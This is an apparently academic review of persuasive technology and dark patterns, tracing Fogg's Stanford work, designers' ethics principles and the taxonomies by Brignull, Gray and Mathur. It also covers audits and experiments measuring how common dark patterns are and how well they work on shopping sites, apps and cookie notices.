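Commercial developers adopted persuasive design without waiting for better evidence. In autumn 2007, Fogg and Dave McClure, who later founded the investment firm 500 Startups, taught a Stanford course on building applications for Facebook. McCloskey (2007) reported in *Stanford Hosts Course on Designing Apps in Facebook* that they would teach students to design "persuasive and engaging user experiences". The 75 students worked in teams of three. Helft reported in *The class that built apps, and fortunes* (New York Times, 2011) that their apps had a combined 16 million users within ten weeks and earned about $1 million from advertising. The most successful, Send Hotness, let people send "hotness" points to their friends. It earned $3,000 a day and grew into a company that its owners sold for a six-figure sum.

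These figures do not show how much the teaching contributed. The apps were free, Facebook apps were a novelty, and there was no comparison group of students who built apps without Fogg. The total also presumably counts a person once for each app they used. Helft writes that the class also influenced start-ups, where its students' approach of releasing simple products quickly and perfecting them later became standard. McClure said that ideas from the course had shaped his investment fund.

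Tristan Harris, the best-known critic of the Stanford programme, is a former student. He worked at Google as a design ethicist and later co-founded the Center for Humane Technology, which campaigns against manipulative products. In written testimony to the Senate Commerce Committee, he described persuasion as "an asymmetry of power", like that between a magician and a volunteer who thinks she has chosen a card freely. He wrote that students at Fogg's laboratory had studied clicker training for dogs, habit formation and social influence. According to The Sociable, he told a House subcommittee that he had studied there with the founders of Instagram and that the industry's products are "designed intentionally for mass deception".

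The journalist Ian Leslie argues in WNYC Studios' *A History of Persuasion* that researchers like Fogg have revived behaviourism, the psychology of reward and punishment, and made it commercially useful. The psychologist Freed goes further in *The Dark Truth Behind the Los Angeles Social Media Addiction Trial*, where he connects Fogg's laboratory with methods that he says technology companies use to addict children.

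Fogg has defended the people he taught and his own record. He told KQED that the early Facebook employees he met sincerely wanted to bring people together, though he agreed with Harris that companies' business goals often conflict with what is good for users. The Stanford Persuasive Tech Lab points out that it taught ethics from 1997, required all its students to read Fogg's 1998 discussion of the subject, and made a video in 2006 to warn the Federal Trade Commission, the US consumer protection agency.

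There is good evidence that Fogg's methods reached the industry. MIT Technology Review reported in 2010 that many of his former students worked at Facebook and Google, that he advised companies including Nike and American Express, and that he charged $1,599 for "boot camps" at his home. He would not discuss the campaigns he had helped to design. The evidence that his programme caused the harms critics describe is much weaker. Companies could have learned about rewards and habits from psychology textbooks, and they had their own commercial reasons to test what kept people online. The laboratory's defence is also incomplete, because giving students a reading list does not control what they build after they graduate.

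### Rules for designers

In 1999, well before the Facebook class, Daniel Berdichevsky and Erik Neuenschwander had published a more specific set of rules, eight principles for persuasive technology. Under these principles, designers' motives and intended outcomes must be ones that would be acceptable if a person did the persuading without technology. Designers must take responsibility for predictable outcomes, the standard behind the latex-allergy example. They must respect users' privacy at least as much as their own, and closely examine any product that passes personal information to third parties. Under the "golden" principle, they must not try to persuade anyone of something they themselves would not consent to be persuaded of.

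Berdichevsky and Neuenschwander also say that designers must not misinform people, even for a good cause. They imagine a bathroom scale that understates a teenage girl's weight to protect her from an eating disorder, and reject it, partly because she may stop trusting such devices if she discovers the truth. Their remaining principle is that designers should disclose their motives, methods and intended outcomes, except when this "would significantly undermine an otherwise ethical goal".

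The exception causes trouble when the principle is applied to a shop that uses persuasion profiles. Suppose the shop has learned that a customer responds to scarcity, and it truthfully tells her that only two pairs of shoes remain. It does not tell her why she, unlike other customers, sees this message. Selling shoes is an ethical goal, and revealing the method would probably reduce sales. If the reduction is large, the exception excuses the shop from disclosure. The principle is therefore weakest where it matters most, because a shop has a stronger excuse for hiding a method that depends more on secrecy.

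Atkinson's 2006 review of Fogg's book proposes a stricter rule, that designers should reveal their intent as soon as a person begins to use the program. The rule has no exceptions, but it doesn't require designers to reveal their method. The shop could comply by saying that it hopes to sell shoes, which customers already know. To cover the profile, a rule would have to require designers to disclose their method even when doing so would lose sales.

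In *Coercion and deception in persuasive technologies* (2018), Timotheus Kampik, Juan Carlos Nieves and Helena Lindgren criticised the usual definitions of persuasive technology, which covered only systems designed to persuade without coercion or deception. They argued that many widely used products are hard to classify by these criteria, and proposed a broader definition that includes coercive and deceptive systems as well as persuasive effects that the developers did not plan. A later conference poster, *The Need for Focused Research on Coercion, Deception*, takes up their argument.

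The drawback of the broader definition is that calling a product "persuasive technology" would no longer imply that it is acceptable, so researchers would have to judge each technique separately. But the narrow definition had allowed them to exclude the film service's telephone line from their field, even though it fits Fogg's behaviour model and the woman trying to cancel has to deal with it under either definition.

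## Naming and classifying dark patterns, 2010–2026

Until 2010, designers had no common name for tricks like the film service's telephone-only cancellation. Harry Brignull, a user-experience designer with a doctorate in cognitive science, named them "dark patterns". In his July 2010 blog post *Dark Patterns*, he asked other designers for examples to use in a short conference talk. He recalls in his book *Deceptive Patterns* that he doubted he would find enough to fill 20 minutes, and that he would have chosen the name more carefully had he known it would catch on.

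### Brignull's types and other early lists

Designers already used the word "antipattern" for bad design that results from laziness or mistakes. Brignull used "dark pattern" for design made carefully, with an understanding of psychology, to trick people into doing things they would not otherwise have done. He wanted techniques that respectable companies used rather than outright scams, which he considered clumsy and easy to spot. His first examples included airlines that add insurance to a customer's basket without asking, and mailing lists that demand a long-forgotten password before anyone can unsubscribe. He also included a non-digital example, supermarkets that sell goods in bundles of different sizes so that shoppers cannot compare prices.

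In August 2010 Brignull started the website darkpatterns.org to name the tricks and shame the companies behind them. The shaming sometimes worked. His *A List Apart* article "Dark Patterns" describes how a member of the site's community accused Audible of signing people up for a monthly membership when they were trying to buy a single audiobook. Audible replied within days and rewrote the offer.

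The site's list grew to 12 types by 2018. A "roach motel" is easy to get into and hard to get out of, like a subscription that takes one click to start and a phone call to end. "Forced continuity" means charging a customer's card without warning when a free trial ends. "Privacy Zuckering", named after Facebook's chief executive, tricks people into sharing more about themselves than they intended. "Confirmshaming", the last addition, makes people feel guilty for saying no. The recipe site delish.com, for example, asked visitors to sign up for a newsletter and worded the option to decline as "No thanks, I'll have a microwave dinner tonight".

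Brignull has since renamed his site deceptive.design. *Theorizing Deception* (2024) explains that many researchers now avoid "dark" because people also use the word to describe skin colour and "deceptive" is more accurate. The second reason is doubtful, since some dark patterns deceive nobody, such as the microwave dinner link or a company's open insistence on a phone call.

In 2010, Conti and Sobiesk published a separate list of what they called "malicious interfaces", which manipulate, exploit or attack users. According to *Integrating Dark Pattern Taxonomies* (2024), 22 undergraduates spent a year collecting examples for Conti and Sobiesk, and about 75 people at a hackers' conference contributed ideas. The list's 11 categories included "obfuscation", which means hiding information or controls that the user wants.

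Other researchers wrote lists for particular kinds of product. In 2013 Zagal and others described seven patterns in video games, such as "grinding", which makes players repeat tedious tasks to progress. In 2016 Bösch and others reversed established design patterns for protecting privacy to produce seven types, such as the "immortal account", which its owner cannot delete.

### Five strategies from designers' complaints

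By 2018 Brignull's list was a standard reference for designers, but it mixed different kinds of categories. "Disguised ad" describes a kind of content, "misdirection" a general technique, and "roach motel" a situation users find themselves in. In *The Dark (Patterns) Side of UX Design* (2018), Gray, Kou and colleagues built a more consistent classification from examples that people had shared online as dark patterns or unethical design.

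Two researchers, one trained in user experience and the other in computer science, searched for two months and collected 118 examples. They found 45 on social media, 40 on practitioners' blogs, 19 in news outlets and 4 on Brignull's site, and met the other 10 while using products themselves. The team first sorted the examples into Brignull's types. Most of them fitted somewhere, but the types overlapped. The team then went through the collection again without fixed categories and grouped the examples by what the designer seemed to be trying to achieve. This produced five strategies:

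- Nagging interrupts what a user is doing, often again and again, with something unrelated. Instagram asked people to turn on notifications and offered only "Not Now" and "OK", so nobody could refuse for good.
- Obstruction makes a task harder than it needs to be, with the intent of putting people off. Stamps.com made customers telephone during business hours to close an account, and mentioned this only in its list of frequently asked questions.
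- Sneaking hides, disguises or delays information that matters to the user. The Boston Globe advertised a subscription for 99 cents, and only the sign-up page explained that the price was for a four-week trial.
- Interface interference uses the presentation of a screen to favour some actions over others. An installer for the program TuneUp showed the "custom" option in grey, as if it were not available.
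- Forced action requires people to do one thing before they can do another. When an update was ready, Windows 10 would not shut down or restart without installing it.

Gray and colleagues noticed that these strategies resemble the persuasive techniques Fogg had listed for designers. Fogg's "reduction", for example, encourages a behaviour by making it easier, and obstruction is the same technique in reverse.

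The collection records what designers and journalists complained about. It shows the range of dark patterns well but cannot show how common each one is. The motives are also guesses, because Gray and colleagues studied screens and descriptions of them and did not interview the people who made the products.

### Six attributes and four reasons to object

In *What Makes a Dark Pattern… Dark?*, Mathur, Kshirsagar and Mayer (2021) compared 19 definitions of dark patterns from academic papers, official reports and legislation. They found that the definitions disagreed with one another and sometimes with their own examples. Gray and colleagues, for instance, had defined dark patterns in 2018 as "deceptive functionality", but one of their examples, nagging, is not inherently deceptive. Mathur, Kshirsagar and Mayer concluded that dark patterns share no single feature but resemble one another in different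 ways, like members of a family. The legal scholar Daniel Solove had described privacy in the same way.

They described the resemblances with six attributes of a product's choice architecture. Five came from *Dark Patterns at Scale*, a 2019 study of shopping websites by Mathur and others.

Four of the attributes concern the options themselves. An asymmetric design makes the option that suits the user harder to take than the one that suits the company. A restrictive design removes options that users should have. A covert design hides how it influences people, for example by including a decoy, a poor option meant only to make another look better. Disparate treatment, which the 2021 paper added, puts one group of users at a disadvantage, as when a game lets paying players skip challenges that everyone else has to complete.

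The other two concern information. A deceptive design gives people false beliefs through false statements, misleading statements or omissions. An information-hiding design obscures information people need or delays showing it. The border between them is vague, since a company that hides a fee until the last page has also omitted it from the earlier pages.

The attributes describe a design without explaining why anyone should object to it. Mathur, Kshirsagar and Mayer treat that as a separate question and offer four possible grounds:

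| Ground | What is wrong with the design | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Individual welfare | It costs the user money, privacy, or time and attention | People's preferences vary and change, so there is no clear baseline for measuring the loss |
| Collective welfare | It weakens competition, obscures prices or damages trust in honest sellers | Someone has to weigh one group's losses against another's gains |
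| Regulatory objectives | It undermines the purpose of an existing law | The law may be easy to apply, but that does not explain why its purpose matters |
| Individual autonomy | It interferes with people's ability to act on their own reasons | Almost any influence on a decision might count, including influence that helps |

A design can be objectionable on one of these grounds but not another. Suppose the woman who wants to leave the film service gives up, keeps paying, and then watches many films she enjoys. She may have no complaint on the welfare ground, but she still has one on the autonomy ground, because she had decided to cancel and the company got in her way. Akbulut and colleagues separate the same two complaints when they distinguish process harm from outcome harm.

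*Regulating Dark Patterns* (2023) argues that the test for dark patterns in European consumer law is their effect on autonomy, and that existing lists fit that law badly because they mostly describe technical features. It proposes a list of six kinds of autonomy violation instead.

### Three levels of detail

By then regulators were also writing lists, often giving new names to existing patterns. Gray, Santos and colleagues (2024) tried to merge the lists in *An Ontology of Dark Patterns Knowledge*. An ontology here is a shared vocabulary that also records how its terms are related. They began with ten lists, five from regulators and five from academics and practitioners, which had 262 entries after two of the lists changed in 2023. They traced each entry to its first appearance, grouped the ones that seemed to describe the same thing, and ended with 65 types, although the abstract gives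 the number as 64.

The types have three levels. The five high-level patterns are general strategies that a company could use with any technology. Four come from the 2018 classification: sneaking, obstruction, interface interference and forced action. The fifth, social engineering, covers appeals to scarcity, urgency and what other people are doing. The 25 meso-level (middle-level) patterns are narrower approaches, and Gray and colleagues define each by the expectation it defeats. A roach motel, for example, defeats the expectation that an action will be as easy to reverse as it was to take. The 35 low-level patterns are specific ways to carry out these approaches on a screen. The immortal account is one way to build a roach motel, which is a form of obstruction.

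Nagging was a separate strategy in 2018 but is now a middle-level type of forced action. It fits there awkwardly, because people can usually dismiss a nagging message without complying.

The levels are useful because people need different amounts of detail. Gray and colleagues suggest that laws can aim at the upper two levels, which do not depend on a particular product. Software that searches for dark patterns works better at the lowest level, where it can look for something specific, such as a particular element of a cookie banner. It cannot easily recognise "obstruction" in general, because somebody has to judge how difficult the task needed to be.

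### One cancellation, classified twice

The film service can show how the 2018 strategies and the 2021 attributes differ. Suppose it now lets the woman start cancelling online, but she meets the following obstacles.

| What she meets | Strategy (2018) | Attribute (2021) |
|---|---|---|
| Her free trial became a paid plan without any warning | Sneaking | Information hiding |
| The "Cancel" link is in small grey type, four menus deep | Obstruction, interface interference | Asymmetric |
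| The site offers her two other plans, one of them a decoy | Interface interference | Covert |
| A timer gives her ten minutes to accept a discount, then starts again | Interface interference | Deceptive |
| The link for refusing the discount reads "No, I don't care about films" | Interface interference | Asymmetric |
| She must complete a survey before she can go on | Forced action | Restrictive |
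| The last page tells her to telephone during office hours | Obstruction | Restrictive |
| Until she calls, the app keeps asking her to stay and offers only "Yes" and "Not now" | Nagging | Asymmetric |
| Customers in another region can cancel with one click | None | Disparate treatment |

The strategies are better than the attributes for describing what the company did. They distinguish the buried link from the repeated requests, while the attributes class both as asymmetric. Because the two problems need different fixes, a designer repairing the site would probably find the strategies more helpful.

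The attributes better explain what is wrong. The 2018 scheme puts the timer and the insulting link in the same category, "toying with emotion", which is a kind of interface interference. But only the timer gives her false information, a difference that matters to anyone who wants to apply a law against deception. The attributes also cover the better treatment of customers elsewhere, which nobody could discover from her screens alone.

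Neither scheme sets a threshold for asymmetry. If signing up took one click, four menus are asymmetric, but so are two, and some websites need several menus because they have many settings. The schemes also don't account for the combined effect of the obstacles, although the woman gives up because there are eight and might have put up with any one of them.

### The growing lists

*Defending Against the Dark Arts* (2023) counted 69 types of dark pattern in eight academic works. *Mapping the Scholarship of Dark Pattern Regulation* (2024) criticized researchers in human-computer interaction for continuing to find patterns in new places and refine their classifications, while paying less attention to which patterns are wrong and how the law should respond. A list that keeps growing is also of little use to a company that wants to know what to avoid.

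One reply is that much of the growth consists of new names for known patterns. The European Data Protection Board, which coordinates the EU's privacy regulators, has a category called "skipping", which Gray and colleagues classify as sneaking. They could also test their scheme when Brignull expanded his list to 16 types and the Board finished its own. These changes added 17 entries to the collection, none of which required a new type.

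The test is encouraging but not very strict, because the people who sorted the new entries had also designed the categories. The four authors settled the groupings by discussion, and more than ten members of an online community of researchers and regulators commented on the draft definitions. Nobody has shown that other people would sort the entries the same way, and the paper leaves formal evaluation to later work. When the authors tried to classify patterns from three further studies, they needed new types only at the lowest level. One was "alphabet soup", from a study of Japanese apps, in which the language on the screen keeps people from understanding important functions. The general strategies therefore seem fairly settled, though new tricks will presumably keep appearing as long as companies make new products.

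Adding to the list would not make it a theory. *Theorizing Deception* notes that academics generally expect a theory to include definitions, a domain, relationships between variables, and specific predictions. The classifications define dark patterns but do not predict which of the film service's obstacles would stop the most customers.

### Whether a dark pattern requires intent

Brignull's 2010 definition depends on intent, because it distinguishes dark patterns from antipatterns by their careful design. Outsiders see only the result, so they cannot tell from a pale grey cancel link whether the designer was cunning or careless.

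*Deceptive Patterns as a Sociotechnical Phenomenon* (2026) notes that deceptive patterns are often more elaborate than antipatterns, which offers a clue to whether a design is deliberate. This would help classify a timer that restarts itself, since nobody builds one by accident, but not a missing button, which could be an oversight.

Brignull described a harder case, in which no one intends to trick users. Many companies run A/B tests, in which they show two versions of a page to different visitors and keep the one that produces more sales. A confusing page often wins because some people buy or sign up without meaning to, and the manager may know only that sales have risen. Brignull warned that careless testing may be causing the web to "evolve toward dark patterns". He added that some businesses adopt them "by mistake or misadventure", then get used to the money and do not want to give it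 up.

Researchers disagree about how to treat such cases. Mathur, Kshirsagar and Mayer found that eight of the 19 definitions they compared required intent. They count California's 2020 privacy law among the eight, but the wording they quote covers interfaces designed "with the substantial effect" of impairing a user's choice, which does not obviously require a bad purpose.

*Beyond Dark Patterns* (2023) leaves intent out. It calls something a dark pattern if it meets two conditions:

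(1) it lacks functions that people expect as standard in a feature of that kind; and

(2) the difference benefits the designer or owner at the user's expense.

If the standard for a subscription is that customers can end it as easily as they started it, telephone-only cancellation meets both conditions, whatever the company intended. But somebody has to set the standard, and if every film service required a phone call, customers might come to expect one. *Beyond Dark Patterns* suggests that organisations publish catalogues of their standards and that regulators compare them. The argument would then be about what the catalogues contain rather than what the designer intended, and people could settle it in public.

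Gray changed his position on intent between his two classifications. In 2018 he and his co-authors defined obstruction as making an interaction harder "with the intent to dissuade" an action. In 2024 he and a different group still defined it as dissuading an action, but no longer required intent, and described dark patterns as impairing people's choices "regardless of the designer's intent". Their "dead end" pattern, in which inactive links keep users from finding information, therefore seems to include a cancellation link that somebody broke by accident.

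It is strange to call a broken link a trick, but the customer is just as stuck. It seems best to ignore intent when classifying a design and to consider it when deciding whom to blame. Berdichevsky and colleagues proposed a standard for persuasive technology that assigns responsibility for reasonably predictable outcomes. Under that standard, the company would not be responsible on the day the link broke, but it would be after months of complaints. In *The Siren Song of LLMs*, Shi, Xiao and colleagues (2026) similarly do not require intent, defining chatbot dark patterns as "intentional or emergent".

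### Dark patterns and ordinary marketing

When Brignull described his library in A List Apart, one reader commented that the techniques were "simply sales 101". Mathur, Kshirsagar and Mayer report that some critics likewise dismiss the research as hand-wringing about aggressive marketing that people tolerate in physical shops. Brignull's own supermarket example gives their view some support.

Some designs are easy to classify as dark patterns because few people would defend them as ordinary salesmanship. *Dark Patterns* (Narayanan, Mathur and colleagues, 2020) mentions that TurboTax hid the free tax-filing program that the US government required it to offer to people with low incomes, so that they would use the paid one. Facebook asked users for their phone numbers to make their accounts more secure, then used the numbers to target advertisements.

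Governments also regulate offline marketing. American oil companies sold the same petrol under various names until 1971, when the Federal Trade Commission required pumps to show standard octane ratings. Online sellers can also do things that physical shops cannot. The legal scholar Ryan Calo argues that they can find and use the technique that works on each customer, as Kaptein's adaptive shop did, and can do so with millions of people.

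Defenders of marketing can answer that customers will leave a company that treats them badly, but Brignull replies that customers first have to notice the bad treatment. An extra few dollars at the checkout will annoy some people, but hardly any will start again on another site, and customers who never see the charge have no reason to leave.

The line between honest and deceptive design is still unclear, and Brignull did not claim otherwise. He described forced continuity as a continuum. Apple's MobileMe was at the honest end, because it explained prominently that a free trial would become a paid plan and sent an email seven days before it did. A credit-rating service was at the other end. It implied that it wanted card details only to check the customer's identity, and revealed further down that it would charge the card every month. A DVD rental company fell between them, because it explained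 the terms clearly at the start but sent no reminder.

The DVD company deceived nobody and its customers had agreed to the terms, so the autonomy objection to it is weak. The welfare objection is stronger, since some people forgot to cancel and paid for months. But Brignull pointed out that fewer people go on to pay if they are sent reminders, and that a company with low profit margins might have to stop offering free trials if it sent them. Anyone counting dark patterns has to decide whether failing to send a reminder is one.

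## Counting dark patterns and measuring their effects, 2019–2022

By 2019 researchers had several lists of dark patterns but few figures on how common the patterns were or how well they worked. They measured how common the patterns were with audits, counting those they found in a set of websites or apps. They measured how well the patterns worked with experiments, showing people different versions of the same screen and comparing their choices. Researchers needed both methods because an audit cannot show whether a pattern changes people's decisions.

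### A crawl of 11,000 shops

For *Dark Patterns at Scale*, the first large audit, Arunesh Mathur and six colleagues wrote software that visited shopping websites and collected their text. They began with a list of 361,102 popular websites from the traffic company Alexa and used a commercial service to pick out the shops. The service correctly classified about 94% of 500 sites that the team had labelled by hand. Keeping only the English-language shops left 19,455 sites.

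A program then searched each shop for product pages. It started from the home page, followed the links that looked most likely to lead to a product, and recognised a product page by its "Add to cart" button. It kept at most five product pages per shop and stopped searching a shop after 15 minutes or 100 pages. The team collected 53,180 product pages from 11,286 shops, and their percentages are based on these shops.

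A second program simulated a customer. It chose a size or colour, added the product to the cart, opened the cart and went to the checkout, but never paid. It saved screenshots and the text of each page, including text that appeared only briefly or kept changing, like the digits of a timer. In a test on 100 product pages, it reached the checkout 66 times.

These visits produced about 13 million pieces of text, too many to read. The team removed duplicates and replaced every number with a placeholder, so that "Only 3 left" and "Only 7 left" became the same message. That left 1.3 million pieces. An algorithm then grouped pieces with similar words into 10,277 clusters. This let a person skim similar messages together and look for dark patterns, which the algorithm could not identify.

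One researcher went through all the clusters and kept 1,768 that might contain dark patterns. Two researchers then examined 200 of these, looking at the screenshots and visiting the sites for context. Their agreement, measured by Cohen's kappa, was 0.74, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance. They settled disagreements by discussion, and one researcher coded the remaining clusters.

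The team found 1,818 instances of dark patterns on 1,254 shops, or 11.1% of those it checked. Popular shops were more likely to have them. Three of the 15 types made up almost three-quarters of the instances: messages that stock was low (632), countdown timers (393) and notices about what other customers were doing (313). Confirmshaming appeared 169 times. Some of the tricks that had made Brignull's list famous were rare. The team found seven cases of items sneaked into the basket and five of hidden costs.

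The low figure for hidden costs is probably due mainly to the crawler stopping at the checkout page, since such charges often appear after a customer has entered an address and card details. The crawler also analysed only text, so it would usually miss a cancel link in pale grey. The team therefore describes 11.1% as a lower bound.

The count is a lower bound only if everything in it really is a dark pattern, which is debatable. A message that two pairs of shoes remain may be true and useful to some customers. To look for false messages, the team had the crawler revisit the relevant sites every four hours for five days. They found that 157 of the 393 timers were deceptive, because the timer restarted with the same offer or ran out while the offer stayed open. They could show deception in only 17 of the 632 low-stock messages, and most of those 17 counted down on a fixed schedule regardless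 of what customers bought.

The team found 234 deceptive instances on 183 shops (1.6% of the shops in the study). This figure is also too low, because they could not check activity notices generated by a shop's own server. Still, someone who regards a truthful low-stock message as ordinary salesmanship would report a far lower prevalence of dark patterns from the same data.

The team also traced many of the activity notices to 22 outside suppliers, whose code was present on 1,066 of the shops. One supplier, Boost, had a web page titled "Fake it till you make it" that explained how to create fake orders. A shop owner could therefore add a dark pattern to a site by installing a plugin, and a regulator could reach many shops by acting against one supplier.

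### Apps and the European Commission's study

Some tricks, such as a download button that opens an advertisement, appear only when a person uses the product. Di Geronimo, Braz and colleagues (2020), in *UI Dark Patterns and Where to Find Them*, therefore audited apps by using them. They took 30 popular free Android apps from each of eight categories, 240 in all. Two of the researchers recorded themselves using each app for ten minutes. They created an account, opened the settings, shopped as far as the checkout, and otherwise used the app for its normal purpose.

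The researchers classified the recordings with Gray's 2018 scheme. After a trial on 40 apps, they worked as a pair because they had noticed that even experts overlook dark patterns in a video. They found at least one dark pattern in 95% of the apps and 1,787 in total, an average of 7.4 per app. The abstract describes this average as seven different types, but the results section shows that it counts instances and that the average app had 4.3 types. The most widespread patterns were giving one option more prominence than another (61% of apps), preselected options (60%) and nagging (55%).

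Di Geronimo and her colleagues could not know what the designers had intended, so they counted any design that seemed to benefit the app more than the user. They counted a request for the phone's location if the "accept" button stood out. They also counted a game that made players watch an advertisement to unlock a feature, though many players would consider this fair in a free game.

The European Commission's *Behavioural study on unfair commercial practices in the digital environment*, published in May 2022 according to Digital Policy Alert, found at least one dark pattern on 97% of the websites and apps most popular with EU consumers. Its investigators posed as customers, a method known as mystery shopping. The most common patterns were hidden information or unequal prominence, preselection, nagging, difficult cancellation and forced registration.

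The audits of shops and apps used different methods, so they do not show that apps are nearly nine times as bad. Mathur's team searched the text of a few pages for messages they could recognise, while Di Geronimo's team spent ten minutes in each app looking for 33 kinds of design, some of them very common. With a longer list or a longer visit, more products will be counted as having "at least one" pattern. A share near 100% is also useless for tracking improvement, because an app that removed six of its seven patterns would still be in the 95%. The number of patterns per app, or the share of apps with a particular pattern, is more informative.

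### An experiment with a dubious service

In *Shining a Light on Dark Patterns* (2021), Luguri and Strahilevitz ran two experiments with representative samples of American consumers to test how effective dark patterns are. In the first, they offered participants a paid data protection plan. The participants did not know that the plan was fake.

One group saw a neutral screen with options to accept or decline. A second group saw a version with mild dark patterns. As Di Geronimo and colleagues describe it, the buttons read "Accept (recommended)" and "Other options", and people could decline only after choosing the second. In the aggressive version, people who tried to decline had to read about identity theft and wait ten seconds.

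| Screen | Accepted the plan | Ratio to neutral screen | Extra acceptances per 100 people |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neutral | 11.3% | 1.0 | – |
| Mild dark patterns | 25.8% | 2.3 | 14.5 |
| Aggressive dark patterns | 41.9% | 3.7 | 30.6 |

If the dark patterns persuaded some people to accept and put nobody off, most of the people who signed up in either group would have declined the plan on a neutral screen. The share is 56% for the mild screen (14.5 out of 25.8) and 73% for the aggressive one.

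Less educated people were more susceptible, and the difference was significant for the mild version. The aggressive version angered people, but the mild one largely did not. A company could therefore more than double its sales with two slightly unfair buttons and receive few complaints, which supports Brignull's point that customers cannot punish treatment they do not notice.

In the second experiment, Luguri and Strahilevitz compared individual techniques and found that hidden information, trick questions and obstruction were the most effective. Messages urging people to act immediately did not increase sales. In both experiments, the price of the service hardly affected sales when the screen contained dark patterns.

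Mathur's team found hundreds of countdown timers in their crawl, but only nine trick questions and 31 subscriptions that were hard to cancel. Timers were therefore among the most common patterns, yet they had no effect in the experiment. They may work better for selling shoes than for selling data protection. They are also easy to install and easy for a text crawler to find. A count of dark patterns is a poor guide to how much harm they do, and a regulator who targeted the most common ones first might achieve little.

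The percentages do not apply directly to real shops. Survey respondents want to finish, and accepting the plan was the quickest way past the aggressive screen, whereas a shopper can close the page. But a real company can repeat its offer every week, and the experimenters made theirs once.

### Cookie notices

Websites in Europe often show notices asking visitors to accept cookies, small files that companies can use to track people from site to site. The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which took effect in 2018, requires consent to such tracking to be freely given, specific, informed and unambiguous. Nouwens, Liccardi and colleagues audited these notices and tested their effects in *Dark Patterns after the GDPR* (2020).

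For the audit they wrote a program that examined notices from the five most popular suppliers on 680 of the 10,000 most visited websites in the UK. The law gave them a standard that the other audits lacked, and they turned part of it into three conditions that software could check:

- Visitors consent by a clear action, such as clicking a button. Continuing to scroll does not count.
- Rejecting all tracking takes no more clicks than accepting it.
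- No optional box is already ticked.

Only 11.8% of the sites met all three conditions. Half had no "reject all" button anywhere, and 56% had boxes already ticked. Nouwens and colleagues consider 11.8% a maximum for legal compliance, because they did not check the colour of the buttons or whether the explanations made sense. *Mapping the Empirical Evidence of the GDPR (In-)Effectiveness* (2023) describes a manual inspection of 300 notices on news sites that found dark patterns in 297.

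The experiment involved 40 people in the United States, where real European notices would rarely interfere. They installed a browser extension and browsed as usual, and every fourth page they opened showed a notice that the researchers had designed. The researchers told them they might sometimes see the European version of a site and asked them to answer according to their own preferences. Each person answered eight designs four times each, for 1,280 answers in total.

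Moving the "reject all" option off the notice's first page raised acceptance by 22 percentage points when the notice blocked the website and by 23 when it was a banner along the edge. People could still refuse by opening the notice's second page, but 93% of interactions ended on the first. Blocking the website made no difference to acceptance among people who answered, but people ignored the banner 106 times and the blocking notice 28 times.

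Extra detail on the first page lowered acceptance by 9 points when it listed the purposes of the tracking, by 20 when it listed the companies that would receive the data, and by 12 when it listed both. It is hard to explain why listing both had a smaller effect than listing the companies alone.

The sample of 40 people was small, but everyone saw every design, so differences in how much people care about privacy cannot explain the results. It is less certain that the same numbers would hold for other people, since the participants' average age was 26 and most came through a computer science mailing list. Nouwens and colleagues suggest that the participants represent a best case because they should understand such notices better than most people.

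A much larger study by Utz and others supports the general finding. It involved more than 80,000 users, according to *Mapping the Empirical Evidence of the GDPR (In-)Effectiveness*, and Nouwens and colleagues report that acceptance rose from 0.16% to 83.55% when the boxes were already ticked. Someone who presses "submit" without touching the boxes refuses tracking in one version and accepts it in the other, so the difference mainly shows how few people touch the boxes. This is a good argument for the legal ban on pre-ticked boxes, though only weak evidence that the ticks changed anyone's mind.

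### Whether users notice

Warnings might help if dark patterns work because people overlook them, but they will do less if people see the patterns and give in anyway. After their audit, Di Geronimo and colleagues showed 589 people 30-second recordings of three apps, two of which contained a dark pattern, and asked after each recording whether they had spotted a "malicious design".

When an app contained a dark pattern, people answered "no" 55% of the time, "unsure" 20% and "yes" 25%. After the researchers revealed the pattern, only 24% of those who had answered "yes" or "unsure" said it was the one they had in mind. By that stricter measure, people recognised the pattern in about 11% of viewings. They did worst with a shop that added insurance to the order by default, where 14% answered "yes", although the trick would have cost them money.

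Some of these people may have noticed the design but not thought it malicious. One participant said that having to watch an advertisement was perhaps so common that people no longer considered it. The participants also watched someone else use the app, so they may have paid less attention than they would have with their own money at stake.

Bongard-Blanchy, Rossi and colleagues (2021), in *I am Definitely Manipulated, Even When I am Aware of it*, took a more favourable view of people's ability to recognise dark patterns. They surveyed a representative sample of 406 people from the UK and showed them ten screens for 10 to 40 seconds each. Nine of the screens contained dark patterns. Participants had to describe anything that might influence them and say why the company had used it. People under 40 and people with more than a high school education were better at this. Many recognised that a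 design was manipulative but were unsure what harm it could do them.

The two studies conflict less than they seem to, because the British participants knew in advance that they were looking for influences, while Di Geronimo's were not asked about malicious designs until the recording had ended. Her participants also became more attentive with the second app, once they knew what the question would be. People seem able to find many dark patterns when told to look for them, but shoppers seldom have reason to look.

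Bongard-Blanchy and colleagues also concluded that awareness does not enable people to resist. *All in one stroke?* (2021), a companion paper on the same survey, reports that people's general awareness did not correlate with how likely they thought they were to be influenced, though those who recognised more of the patterns rated themselves as less likely to be.

This evidence is weaker than the paper's title suggests, because the survey's participants only read an explanation of each pattern and estimated whether it would work on them. People may be poor judges of that. Fogg and Nass's flattery experiment is better evidence, because its participants received the empty praise. A stronger test would be to run an experiment like Luguri and Strahilevitz's, warn half the participants, and compare how many in each half accepted the plan.

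### What audits and experiments depend on

These methods worked because the products had three convenient features. First, the interface was mostly fixed. If every visitor to a shop sees the same countdown timer, a crawler needs to visit only once, and anyone who doubts the result can check it. But by 2019 Qubit, one of the suppliers that Mathur's team identified, was advertising notices tailored to each customer's preferences and background. A crawler has no purchase history, so it records only what a shop shows to new visitors. Kaptein's adaptive shop would have passed such an audit until it had collected some data about its visitor. Researchers who later counted dark patterns in language models had the same difficulty with every conversation.

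Experimenters also need a plausible neutral version for comparison. An "accept" button beside an equally prominent "decline" button is a reasonable one that few people would call unfair to the seller. Other cases are harder. A cookie notice that names the companies receiving the data and one that leaves them for a later page might both seem fair, yet acceptance differed by 20 points. Either could serve as the baseline, and the choice would change the measured effect of every other design. The law can partly settle the choice for cookie notices, but it is not obvious what the neutral version of a game that rewards daily visits would be.

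The third feature was a choice that researchers could observe. Clicking "accept" takes a moment, leaves a record, and means the same thing for everyone. Experimenters do not have to ask whether people feel manipulated or guess what the designer was thinking. But they cannot tell from a click whether the person understood the offer or regretted the choice later. Nouwens and colleagues tried to find out by showing participants a chart of their own answers. Eleven participants disagreed, at least somewhat, that the answers matched the privacy settings they wanted, and the most common explanation for a mismatch was the design of the notices.

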